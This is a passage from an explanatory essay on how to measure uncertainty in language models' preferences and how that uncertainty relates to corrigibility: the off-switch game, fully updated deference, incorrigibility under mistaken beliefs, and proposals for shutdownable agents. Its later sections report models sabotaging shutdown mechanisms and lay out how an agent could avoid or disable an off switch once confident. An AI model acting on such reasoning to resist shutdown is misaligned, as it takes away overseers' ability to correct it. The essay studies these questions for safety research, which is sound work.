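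*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* estimates this conversion for 12 models choosing between investment portfolios. At equal risk, an extra percentage point of expected return raises a portfolio's score by 1.48 in Gemma 4 (31B) but only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 (8B). Given that one-point difference, Gemma would pick the higher-return portfolio 81% of the time and Llama 51%. Gemma may put more weight on returns, or the same weight may produce larger differences in its scores.

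The random draw adds equally large errors to every comparison, so it can't explain why Y has a larger variance than X. That difference must come from the scores, where it could reflect doubt, imitation or sensitivity to wording.

At temperature zero, the model always gives the word with the highest score instead of sampling at random. The order of the options and the wording of the prompt still affect the scores, as does any uncertainty the model has. Temperature zero also makes a choice the model would otherwise make 51% of the time indistinguishable from one it would make 99% of the time.

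Answers can vary even at temperature zero. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that repeated runs on reasoning tasks still gave different results. It lists several possible causes, including how servers group requests and how some models route text through different parts of their network.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The means estimated at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99, which shows that the ranking does not depend on temperature. This result gives little information about noise, because a correlation doesn't change when all the means shrink or grow by the same factor.

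### When a model always answers A

When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference in a forced choice by always answering "A" or always answering "B". As evidence, they show that utilities fit better for many models after averaging over both orders.

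A simple bias toward the label "A" would produce the same results. If the label adds a fixed bonus to an option's score, the model will answer "A" in both orders whenever the difference in value is smaller than the bonus. Averaging over orders would also improve the fit. Changing the dollar amount slightly would test for exact indifference. A model that is indifferent at $3,000 should take $3,100 over the car, whereas a model with a label bias or a preferential gap might still answer "A" in both orders.

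*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measured label bias by offering models two identical portfolios. Llama 3.1 (8B) was the least biased, with an average index equivalent to about a 58/42 split between the labels. Several others, including Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, put almost all their probability on one label. A bias that large can also decide choices between different portfolios that a model values almost equally.

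Averaging the answers over both orders does not fully correct for the bias. Suppose the restaurant's score is 1.15 higher than home's, and the label A adds 3. The model picks the restaurant 98% of the time when it is option A and 14% of the time when it is option B. The average is 56%, but it would be 76% without the bias. The average therefore understates the model's preference, and at a temperature of zero it would be exactly 50%.

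Averaging the scores instead solves this problem. A's lead over B is 4.15 when the restaurant is A and 1.85 when home is A. Half the difference between these leads, 1.15, is the restaurant's lead without the bias. The portfolio experiments use this correction, which requires the scores or good estimates of the choice probabilities.

### Splitting the variance

An experimenter can measure how much of the variation comes from sampling, order and wording. Suppose a model chooses between the restaurant and home at a temperature of 1, and the experimenter uses three wordings with the same meaning. The restaurant's share is as follows:

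| Wording | Restaurant listed first | Restaurant listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 74% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% |
| 3 | 72% | 48% |

The average is again 76%. If we count the restaurant as 1 and home as 0, the answers have a total variance of 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses the law of total variance to split variation in models' test results into parts due to the question, the prompt and the repeated run. The same method works here:

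- Repeated samples: the average of p(1 − p) over the six cells is 0.155, or 85% of the total.
- Option order: the averages for the two orders are 88% and 64%, each 12 points from 76%, so the variance is 0.12² = 0.014, or 8%.
- Wording: the averages for the three wordings are 86%, 82% and 60%, which have a variance of 0.013, or 7%.

More samples would not correct for a poor choice of wording. An experimenter who used only the third wording would get an increasingly precise estimate of 60%, and one who used only the first would get 86%.

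At a temperature of zero, the model picks the restaurant in five of the six cells and home in the other. The variance drops only to 0.139, and all of it now comes from order and wording. They contribute five times as much variance as they did at a temperature of 1, because zero temperature turns the difference between 48% and 70% into a difference between 0% and 100%.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise by running one wording with ten random seeds, and sensitivity to wording by running 30 prompts at a temperature of zero. For choices between two options, testing wordings at a temperature of zero could greatly overstate how much wording matters at ordinary temperatures.

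*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that, in actual preference data, 1–20% of the variance in win rates typically came from the prompt and 3–43% from which items the model was comparing. For nearly all models and datasets, results differed more between prompts than sampling alone would explain.

None of these parts measures value uncertainty. A model certain that the restaurant is worth 1 and a model with serious doubts could both produce the whole table. Doubt is most likely to show up in the wording part, because a new wording can draw attention to a relevant reason, much as a review does. The order of the options gives the model no reason to change its estimate.

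A statistical model can also include several kinds of error from the start. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines 15 choice tests and fits a single utility function with logit errors and uniform lapses. Logit errors become rare when one option is much better, but lapses do not, so easy questions help separate the two. The choice rule has no separate term for uncertainty about value.

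### Moral verdicts that flip

If a model gives varied answers to a moral question, it may also be easy to sway. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Four models chose among five verdicts, which included blaming the narrator, the other party, both or neither.

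For 200 of the dilemmas, each model answered 15 times at a temperature of 0.4. The researchers measured the spread of its verdicts by normalised entropy,

NE = −(1/log 5) × Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers giving verdict k. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives all five equally often. A 76–24 split between two verdicts gives 0.34. The average ranged from 0.04 for GPT-4.1 to 0.16 for DeepSeek V3.

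Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then rewrote the dilemmas, trying to keep the moral conflict the same, and counted how often the verdict flipped. They compared the new verdicts with each model's first answer and calculated entropy only from its other 14 answers, so that one odd answer could not affect both measures. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. As entropy rose from 0.05 to 0.4, the predicted chance of a flip rose from 15–25% to 35–55%.

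An agent in doubt would behave this way, but close scores alone can explain the behavior. If one verdict leads by 0.2, repeated answers will vary, and a rewrite that shifts the scores by 0.5 can reverse the lead. If it leads by 3, both are unlikely. A model that is certain the two parties are almost equally to blame would also have close scores.

Low entropy is also an unreliable sign of stability:

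| Change | Verdicts that flipped, all models | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (disagreement between repeated runs) | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Trivial edits to the story | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| A different narrative point of view | 24.3% | 17.2% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% | 39.0% |
| No set list of verdicts | 55.0% | 47.0% |

GPT-4.1 almost always gave the same verdict when given the same prompt again. Moving the instructions to the system message, the text that sets up a conversation before the user's first message, changed 39% of its verdicts, even though the move added no moral information. The last row is less certain because another model had to sort the free-form answers into verdicts.

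### Greater decisiveness in newer models

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 22 models whether they would break a moral rule in difficult cases, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They asked each question in three forms and two orders, repeated each combination ten times at a temperature of 1, and averaged the 60 answers. This prevents a bias towards one label or form from being mistaken for a moral view.

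In 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 50%. For most developers, newer models were less likely to break the rule than older ones, often with a probability below 25%. Models in a 2023 study of the same kind of dilemma were closer to an even split.

The newer models may have fewer moral doubts, or their training may have taught them to give firm answers. Most models still became 5–15 percentage points more likely to break the rule when the researchers emphasised the good that breaking it would do, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims close relations. Models that followed the rules firmly at first shifted about as much as the others.

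Training can also reduce decisiveness. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured it on 500 items as the average of

|2P(x over y) − 1|,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a certain choice. A 76% share gives 0.52. They trained Qwen3-14B on invented documents that described a model with unusual behaviour, such as promoting itself. Its average score fell from 0.653 to 0.334. If every pair had the same share, that would be a drop from 83% to 67%.

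Nutter and colleagues treat this as damage to the model's preferences. The gaps in value between the items may have shrunk, but the score could also have dropped this much if the gaps stayed the same and the noise roughly doubled. The training might also have given the model reasons to doubt what it had valued. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### Whether the fitted utilities are values

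All of this assumes that the models have values to be unsure about. Mazeika and colleagues argue that they do, citing more than consistent answers to one kind of question. Larger models valued a lottery at close to the average utility of its prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the estimated values changed little when the researchers translated the questions, relabelled the options or added long passages of computer code.

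Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these values motivate a model. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, such as lives saved in different countries. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking.

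Three language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promised outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7–53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models were capable of better work, since telling them how important it was to perform well improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, and those texts won 76.8% of the time. The promised outcomes could also affect the writing. Texts written to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no stated cause.

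This is strong evidence that a high fitted utility does not automatically act as an incentive, but weaker evidence that the models have no values. A model might not believe in the sponsor, or might hold that the quality of its work shouldn't depend on a reward. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

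Another problem is that models' numerical answers can be inconsistent with one another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, they should pay $20 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, which suggests that no single utility function can summarise them. The judgments were about someone else's preferences, so the models could still have consistent values of their own. But the results show that a model can discuss preferences fluently without using a single scale of value.

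*Incoherent Values?* (2026) applies a stricter test to outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. It arranges them in ladders. The outcomes in each ladder differ in one relevant property, so each should be better than the one below. As with the restaurant voucher, the experimenter knows the correct answer without knowing the model's values.

On this evidence, the fits describe stable tendencies in how models answer, but they are a much weaker guide to what the models will pursue in other tasks. Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models were more averse to outcomes in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, would be reversed. This finding is more directly related to deference, but as they acknowledge, it does not show that the models would resist such a change.

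### Separating a model's own utility from its compliance

An assistant that chooses for a person may follow the person's preferences on some occasions and its own on others. Its choices would then vary even if neither set of preferences did. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models such an assistant as a mixture of two logit choosers:

P(x from S) = α × u(x)/Σu + (1 − α) × v(x)/Σv,

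where u gives the person's positive weights on the options, v gives the assistant's own, and the sums cover all the options in the menu S. The parameter α measures compliance, the probability that the assistant follows the person. Alignment is a separate matter and depends on how similar u and v are.

The method relies on Luce's axiom, now known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. A single logit chooser obeys this axiom, but a mixture of two different logit choosers generally does not.

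In Suleymanov's example, the person gives x, y and z weights of 3, 2 and 1. When all three are available, the assistant chooses each a third of the time, so it seems to have no preference. When z is unavailable, it chooses x with probability 7/15 and y with probability 8/15, so removing z changes the odds between x and y.

Let S contain all three options and T only x and y. Write a for the assistant's probabilities and h for the person's. Compliance is then

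α = [a(x,S)a(y,T) − a(y,S)a(x,T)] / [a(x,S)h(y,T) + h(x,S)a(y,T) − a(x,T)h(y,S) − h(x,T)a(y,S)].

The numerator is 1/45 and the denominator is 2/45, so the assistant follows the person half the time. Removing the person's contribution gives the assistant's choice probabilities for the other half. For x, the probability is (1/3 − 1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/6. The same calculation gives 1/3 for y and 1/2 for z. The assistant's own weights for x, y and z are therefore 1, 2 and 3, which reverses the person's ranking.

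If the analyst sees only the assistant's choices, four or more options are generally enough to recover both sets of weights. But the analyst can't tell which set is the assistant's and which is the person's, so an assistant that complies 80% of the time looks the same as one that complies 20% of the time with the two sets swapped. And if the assistant always chooses as the person does, it could be because it always complies or because it has the same weights.

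The result also applies to a single agent whose tastes alternate between two value systems. Such an agent generally violates the axiom. An agent with fixed values and logit errors obeys it, and so does an unsure agent that averages two value systems before choosing with logit errors, since it acts on one set of values. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines the related possibility that one model's repeated choices combine several rankings.

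Suleymanov's results are theoretical, and applying them to language models would be difficult. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested the axiom by adding a third portfolio worse than the other two. Llama 3.1 (8B) came closest to satisfying it. Its average score was equivalent to the odds between the original two portfolios changing by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 15 for Gemma 4. Violations tended to be larger in models with stronger label bias, so an analyst could mistake a bias for a hidden set of values. Normally distributed errors can also violate the axiom without any mixture.

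### What experimenters can do with copies

Language models allow experiments that are impossible with people. Experiments on people often pool subjects with different tastes, whereas copies of a model are identical. If two copies answer differently, the difference must come from their prompts, the random draw or the way the computers ran them. The model also starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so it can't hedge across conversations or repeat an answer out of habit.

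An experimenter who has access to a model's scores can get exact choice probabilities from a single run. Without the scores, estimating a 76% share with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,800 sampled answers. If the model reasons before it answers, however, the final scores apply only to that piece of reasoning. The overall probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written.

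Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity, to estimate each outcome's mean and variance. In larger models, the probes accounted for choices almost as well as the original fit, which suggests that these models represent something like utility internally. But the probes were trained on the same forced choices, so they don't show whether a large variance reflects doubt.

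To test whether a model is unsure of an outcome's value, an experimenter could make several copies of a conversation just before a choice. One copy could get an argument about how much the outcome matters, and another an irrelevant passage of the same length. If the model is unsure, the argument should change its scores more than the irrelevant passage does.

A model that agrees with whatever it reads would also pass this test, so two more copies could read the same pair of opposing arguments in opposite orders. Their estimates should roughly match if the model weighs the arguments, but not if it follows whichever one it read last.

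## The off-switch game: when uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer

In the cases so far, an agent with doubts could read a review, wait, or pay for advice before making the choice itself. It could also let someone better informed choose. AI safety researchers care most about one version of this, in which an AI system leaves a human able to switch it off.

A system with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite this incentive. The researchers looked for ways to adjust a utility function so that an agent would accept being switched off, but at best this made the agent indifferent to being switched off.

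*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. Because the robot values whatever the human wants, its uncertainty about the human's wishes is value uncertainty.

### The game and its payoffs

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

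| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

If the human is rational, they allow the action when U is at least 0 and stop it otherwise. Waiting then yields the higher of U and 0, so on average it is at least as good as acting, which yields U, or switching off, which yields 0. Δ therefore can't be negative, which is the first part of Theorem 1.

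The second part says that Δ is positive if the robot thinks U could be either above or below 0. For a robot that would otherwise act, waiting changes the result only when U is negative, so

Δ = P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0].

For a robot that would otherwise act, the expected gain from deferring to the human is the chance that the action is harmful times the average harm when it is. This gain is positive even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. For a robot that would otherwise switch itself off, the gain comes instead from the cases in which the action turns out to be good.

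The agent has an incentive to defer only because the human's decision depends on U. If a random event triggered the off switch with some fixed probability, waiting would be worth a fraction of E[U], which is never more than the agent could get by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

Suppose the robot is certain that U equals some number u. If u is positive, Δ is −(1 − π(u))u, which is negative unless the human always allows the action. If u is negative, Δ is π(u)u, which is negative unless the human always stops it. A robot that is certain of a nonzero value will therefore defer only to a human who never makes a mistake, and even then it gains nothing by deferring (Corollary 1).

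In practice, a robot that is certain about values can still have an incentive to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human may know some fact about the world that the robot doesn't. Willingness to defer can therefore indicate doubt about facts as well as values.

### Handing over the restaurant decision

The three agents in the restaurant example can also play the off-switch game. Suppose each agent can make the evening's choice itself or hand it to one of two humans, neither of whom makes mistakes. The first human knows exactly what the restaurant is worth to the agent tonight, while the second knows only that restaurants are worth 1 on average.

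| Agent | Chooses for itself | Informed human chooses | Human who knows the average chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Fluctuating | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Noisy | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Being bound to A is worth 1.00 to all three agents. For the unsure agent, 31% of restaurants are worse than staying at home, by 1.28 on average, so deferring to an informed human raises its expected value by 0.31 × 1.28 = 0.40. Reading one review gives the agent half of that gain, and only the human can provide the rest.

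The noisy agent gets 1.00 by deferring to either human, which is more than it gets by choosing for itself. But a reservation would protect it from its errors just as well, so it doesn't need a human who knows more than it does. The fluctuating agent loses 0.20 if it defers to a human who knows only its average taste, and a human who could read its mood would do no better than the agent does alone.

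An observer could therefore tell the three agents apart by offering them different humans to defer to. Only the unsure agent would give something up to let the informed human decide, rather than decide for itself or be bound to A.

### A human who makes mistakes

Real humans do press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a noisily rational human, who follows the logit formula:

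π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)).

Here β is the inverse of the precision, so a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive is

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C),

where π′ is the slope of π, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random. The first is what it gains because the human's decisions track U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

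Normally distributed errors are easier to calculate with. If the human's error has standard deviation τ, handing over is worth

μΦ(μ/S) + (σ²/S)φ(μ/S), where S = √(σ² + τ²).

Here is what that comes to for the unsure agent before it reads a review, and for an agent that is certain A is worth 1:

| Human's error | Unsure agent | Certain agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
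| 1.41 | 1.26 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

If the alternative is being bound to A, the unsure agent keeps deferring until the human's error reaches about 3.3, while the certain agent stops as soon as there is any error. If the certain agent also makes errors, it will defer to a human who makes smaller ones, but it would still rather be bound to A.

An agent is sometimes right to refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler wouldn't know much about it.

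*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the robot's beliefs are normally distributed. It shows that, to decide whether to defer, the robot needs to know only how likely the action is to be good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and how often the human decides correctly in each case. If the human errs equally often whatever the stakes, the unsure agent prefers to be bound to A once the error rate passes 22%. If the agent can read a review and choose for itself, the limit is 11%.

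Adding doubt until a robot always defers can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots were most useful when they were as uncertain as their evidence warranted. Extra doubt strengthened their incentive to defer but made them worse at choosing actions, especially when they had many to choose from.

### Deferring by chance

Suppose tests show that an agent leaves the decision to a human 95% of the time. If each choice to defer is random and independent, the probability that it defers 100 times in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The probability that it bypasses the human at least once in those 100 decisions is therefore about 99.4%.

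An unsure agent may also defer only some of the time, depending on its estimate. Suppose it has read tonight's review and asking the human carries a penalty of 0.1. It should ask whenever its estimate is between −1.53 and 1.53, which happens on 61% of evenings. On the other evenings, asking would gain it less than 0.1. An agent that asked at random 61% of the time would have the same overall rate of asking, but it would be just as likely to skip asking when its estimate was near zero as when it was far from zero.

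An agent with a reason to defer won't necessarily do so reliably. If the unsure agent had the noisy agent's errors when deciding whether to defer, then with a gain of 0.40 over being bound to A, it would defer only about three times in five. Its errors would have to be six times smaller for it to defer 95% of the time.

The figure of 99.4% also assumes independence, which is doubtful for a language model. If a particular phrase in the prompt triggers the failure, the model could defer thousands of times and then bypass the human whenever that phrase appears.

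A developer who mistakes an unsure agent for a noisy one can also train away useful behavior. Suppose an agent picks A 76% of the time, and the developer rewards it for consistency until it always picks A. This raises a noisy agent's result from 0.76 to 1.00 but lowers an unsure agent's from 1.20 to 1.00, because the unsure agent has stopped acting on its reviews.

That agent might still know that it is unsure, in which case an informed human is still worth 1.40 to it. Or the training might have taught it to treat A as worth exactly 1, so that it would see no gain in handing over the decision and would bypass any human who sometimes made mistakes. The record of its choices looks equally good in all these cases. A better check is to measure, before and after the training, what the agent would give up to have an informed human decide.

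### When the agent has learned enough

The incentive to defer shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose the unsure agent's reviews keep its estimate at 1. Before any reviews, deferring to an informed human is worth 0.40 more than acting. This advantage falls to 0.20 after one review, 0.08 after three and 0.004 after fifteen. If the human makes mistakes 1% of the time regardless of the stakes, the agent still defers after ten reviews but not after fifteen.

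An agent that is unsure what humans want can do better than obey them. It can study them until it has learned everything it expects to learn, and then act on its conclusions even if they object. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised it as an objection to the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which produced the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a similar limitation. In their game the human's decision is the only source of information, and a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

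An agent that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting, but people most need the off switch when the agent is confident and wrong.

This can happen if the agent was never uncertain about the right question. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI has real value uncertainty because it isn't sure which colour that is. It would accept advice about colours, but that advice would never make it question whether to make paperclips.

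### Errors in the agent's starting assumptions

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works through a case of this kind. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's value and tells the system what to do.

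With probability 10%, the programmers have made a sign error, and the system believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain and still regards the human as informative, but both possible values are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. In half of these cases the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the game isn't worth playing.

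Carey then adds a shutdown command partway through the risky path. The new command doesn't help because the faulty system has no more reason to obey it than the earlier one. Theorem 1 doesn't apply because it requires correct beliefs about what the possible values are.

Hard-coding the system to obey the shutdown command helps. The human recommends the safe action and shuts the system down if it takes the risky one. This policy earns 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route where nobody can give the command, it takes that route.

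Carey tries two repairs. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes even a working system shut down. The second gives the system exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing, so that obeying doesn't lower its expected reward. This works if avoiding the command slightly reduces the system's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for example because the system can reuse the button's parts.

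Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible, perhaps one small verified module. A mechanism that works only if all the system's beliefs are correct isn't much use in an emergency, because an emergency suggests that at least one of them is wrong.

The agent's beliefs about the human can cause trouble even without a programming error. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant that may book a hotel for its user. The assistant believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to the user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if the user always answers correctly.

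Suppose the user's answer is misleading with probability ε, because of a bad line, a lie or self-deception. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. An assistant that starts out more confident should stop asking at a lower error rate.

In the same example, the assistant can want to learn the user's answer without wanting to defer to it. With ε at 2%, it would still be willing to hear the answer, because information can't make it worse off. But after hearing "no", it would estimate the hotel's value at 2.8 and book it anyway. An experimenter who only saw it listen might mistake this for deference, so the experiment needs to include cases in which the user says no.

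Neth acknowledges that not deferring is reasonable if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human values correctly. If they have to specify the assistant's initial beliefs about those values correctly instead, they may not have gained much.

### Telling the human's values from the human's errors

To interpret a press of the off switch, the robot needs to know how the human's decisions relate to the human's values. The scale problem arises here because the human's approval rate gives only the ratio of value to error.

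Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the ambiguity is much worse if the robot can't assume anything about how the human makes mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The robot sees only the behaviour, and any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

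Suppose a human always switches the robot off when it is about to break a vase. Here are four explanations:

- The human values vases and acts sensibly.
- The human hates vases and always does the opposite of what would serve that aim.
- The human values nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The human values pressing the button in this exact situation, and nothing beyond that.

They all predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observation won't help. The second would reverse the robot's reasoning, because a press of the switch would mean the action was good.

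Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for simple explanations doesn't resolve this ambiguity. The agent that hates vases and always chooses wrongly is about as simple to describe as the one that loves vases and chooses sensibly, since reversing two signs turns one description into the other. The last two explanations are simpler than any realistic account of human values and biases, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour itself.

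The robot therefore needs normative assumptions, which don't come from observation. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The off-switch game makes one such assumption, that the human is noisily rational. This is useful because it implies that the human is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. But it describes some people badly. A robot that relied on it would mistake the results of a person's consistent bias for something the person values.

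### Learning from the human's stated preferences

In the original game, the robot's beliefs are given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model how the robot forms those beliefs. The human first sends a message made up of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate the human's utility, then acts, does nothing or defers.

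Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, develop this further in a paper from December 2025. The robot fits a version of Thurstone's model, with a probability distribution over possible utility functions. The best response depends on both parties:

| | Human makes no errors | Human makes errors |
|---|---|---|
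| Robot certain of the human's utility | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Robot unsure | Deferring is always best | Deferring is best if the doubt is large enough relative to the errors |

In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that kept a distribution over possible utility functions deferred in some cases, and which of three methods they used to approximate the distribution made little difference. This result partly addresses another of Neth's objections, that exact belief updating is too hard to compute. The simulations don't address his point that an agent may refuse information if it gives extra weight to worst cases or distrusts its own future reasoning.

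The single-estimate robot is relevant to language models because developers often train them with a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer and gives each answer one score. Sampling from a language model makes its behaviour vary, but no amount of randomness supplies the missing distribution over values, so sampling doesn't give the model this kind of reason to defer.

Even a small penalty for communicating changes the results. A robot that is certain will then avoid asking even a human who never errs, and an unsure one will ask only if it expects to gain more than the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to stay in charge shouldn't penalise a system for asking.

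They also show how forced choices can make a rational human look noisy. Suppose one restaurant scores 3 points higher than another on food but 1 point lower on quiet, and the human has no fixed way of trading these off. Each time the human is forced to choose, they settle on a different weight for food between 0 and 1 and put the rest on quiet. If every weight is equally likely, the human picks the restaurant with better food 75% of the time. If that restaurant were better on both, the human would pick it every time.

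A robot that allows only for errors will treat the 75% as error. If it is also certain of the human's average weights, it will have no reason to defer, even though the human hasn't made a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that they can't compare the options, which in effect reports a preferential gap. With that answer available, deferring to a rational human is again never worse than the alternatives.

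### Deferring without being unsure

Benavoli and colleagues don't rely on uncertainty alone to make an agent accept shutdown. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system message than in the user's message. These models are more than a year old, and because they resisted only some of the time, it's unclear whether they had a reason to resist or were behaving erratically.

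A designer could give a system a bonus for obeying shutdown instructions, but enough tasks can outweigh any finite bonus. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth 3, disobeying is worth more once 34 tasks are at stake. An infinite bonus makes every obedient plan worth infinity, so the system can't rank good ones above bad ones.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic ordering, in which the system ranks plans first by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and uses task performance only to break ties. It therefore obeys no matter how sure it is that obeying is a mistake, and it can still do its job when it hasn't been told to shut down.

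This works well when each plan either obeys or doesn't. If plans carry slightly different risks of interfering with shutdown, they almost never tie, and the task might never affect which plan the agent chooses. Benavoli and colleagues recognize this problem for a rule such as "do not kill", which could forbid driving, but think that shutdown instructions are clear enough to avoid it. Their model leaves out time, so it doesn't cover a system that acts in advance to prevent anyone from giving the instruction.

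In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks the models not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because training may have left them with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This reason to defer applies however confident a model is, since a model with flawed values might be very confident in them.

The case for oversight here depends on the developer's uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns an action a value of 1 with certainty. The developer thinks that such a model is right 90% of the time, and that in the other 10% of cases its values are flawed and the action does 10 units of harm. Oversight adds nothing under the model's estimate, but under the developer's, the action is worth −0.1 on average without oversight and 0.9 with an overseer who stops the harmful cases.

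If a model accepted the developer's figures as evidence about itself, it would be unsure in the ordinary sense. But the request is meant to apply even if the model doesn't accept them. This avoids the problem of fully updated deference, since nothing the model learns about human values would end its reason to cooperate. Training therefore has to instil the disposition to cooperate directly, and a model that learned it imperfectly could still lapse occasionally.

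Deferring is therefore weak evidence that a model has doubts about its values. An experimenter could learn more by changing what the model believes about the human. An expected-value maximiser that is unsure of its values should stop deferring if it is told that the human knows no more than it does and makes more mistakes. A model that follows a rule of supporting oversight should keep deferring.

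## Agents trained to choose at random between shutdown times

An unsure agent has a reason to accept the off switch only while it thinks the human knows something it doesn't. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes a route to safety that doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the human. Developers would train agents to have no preference about when shutdown comes, then check whether they choose at random between an earlier and a later shutdown. The developers would want this randomness and interpret it as a lack of preference.

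### Preferences with gaps

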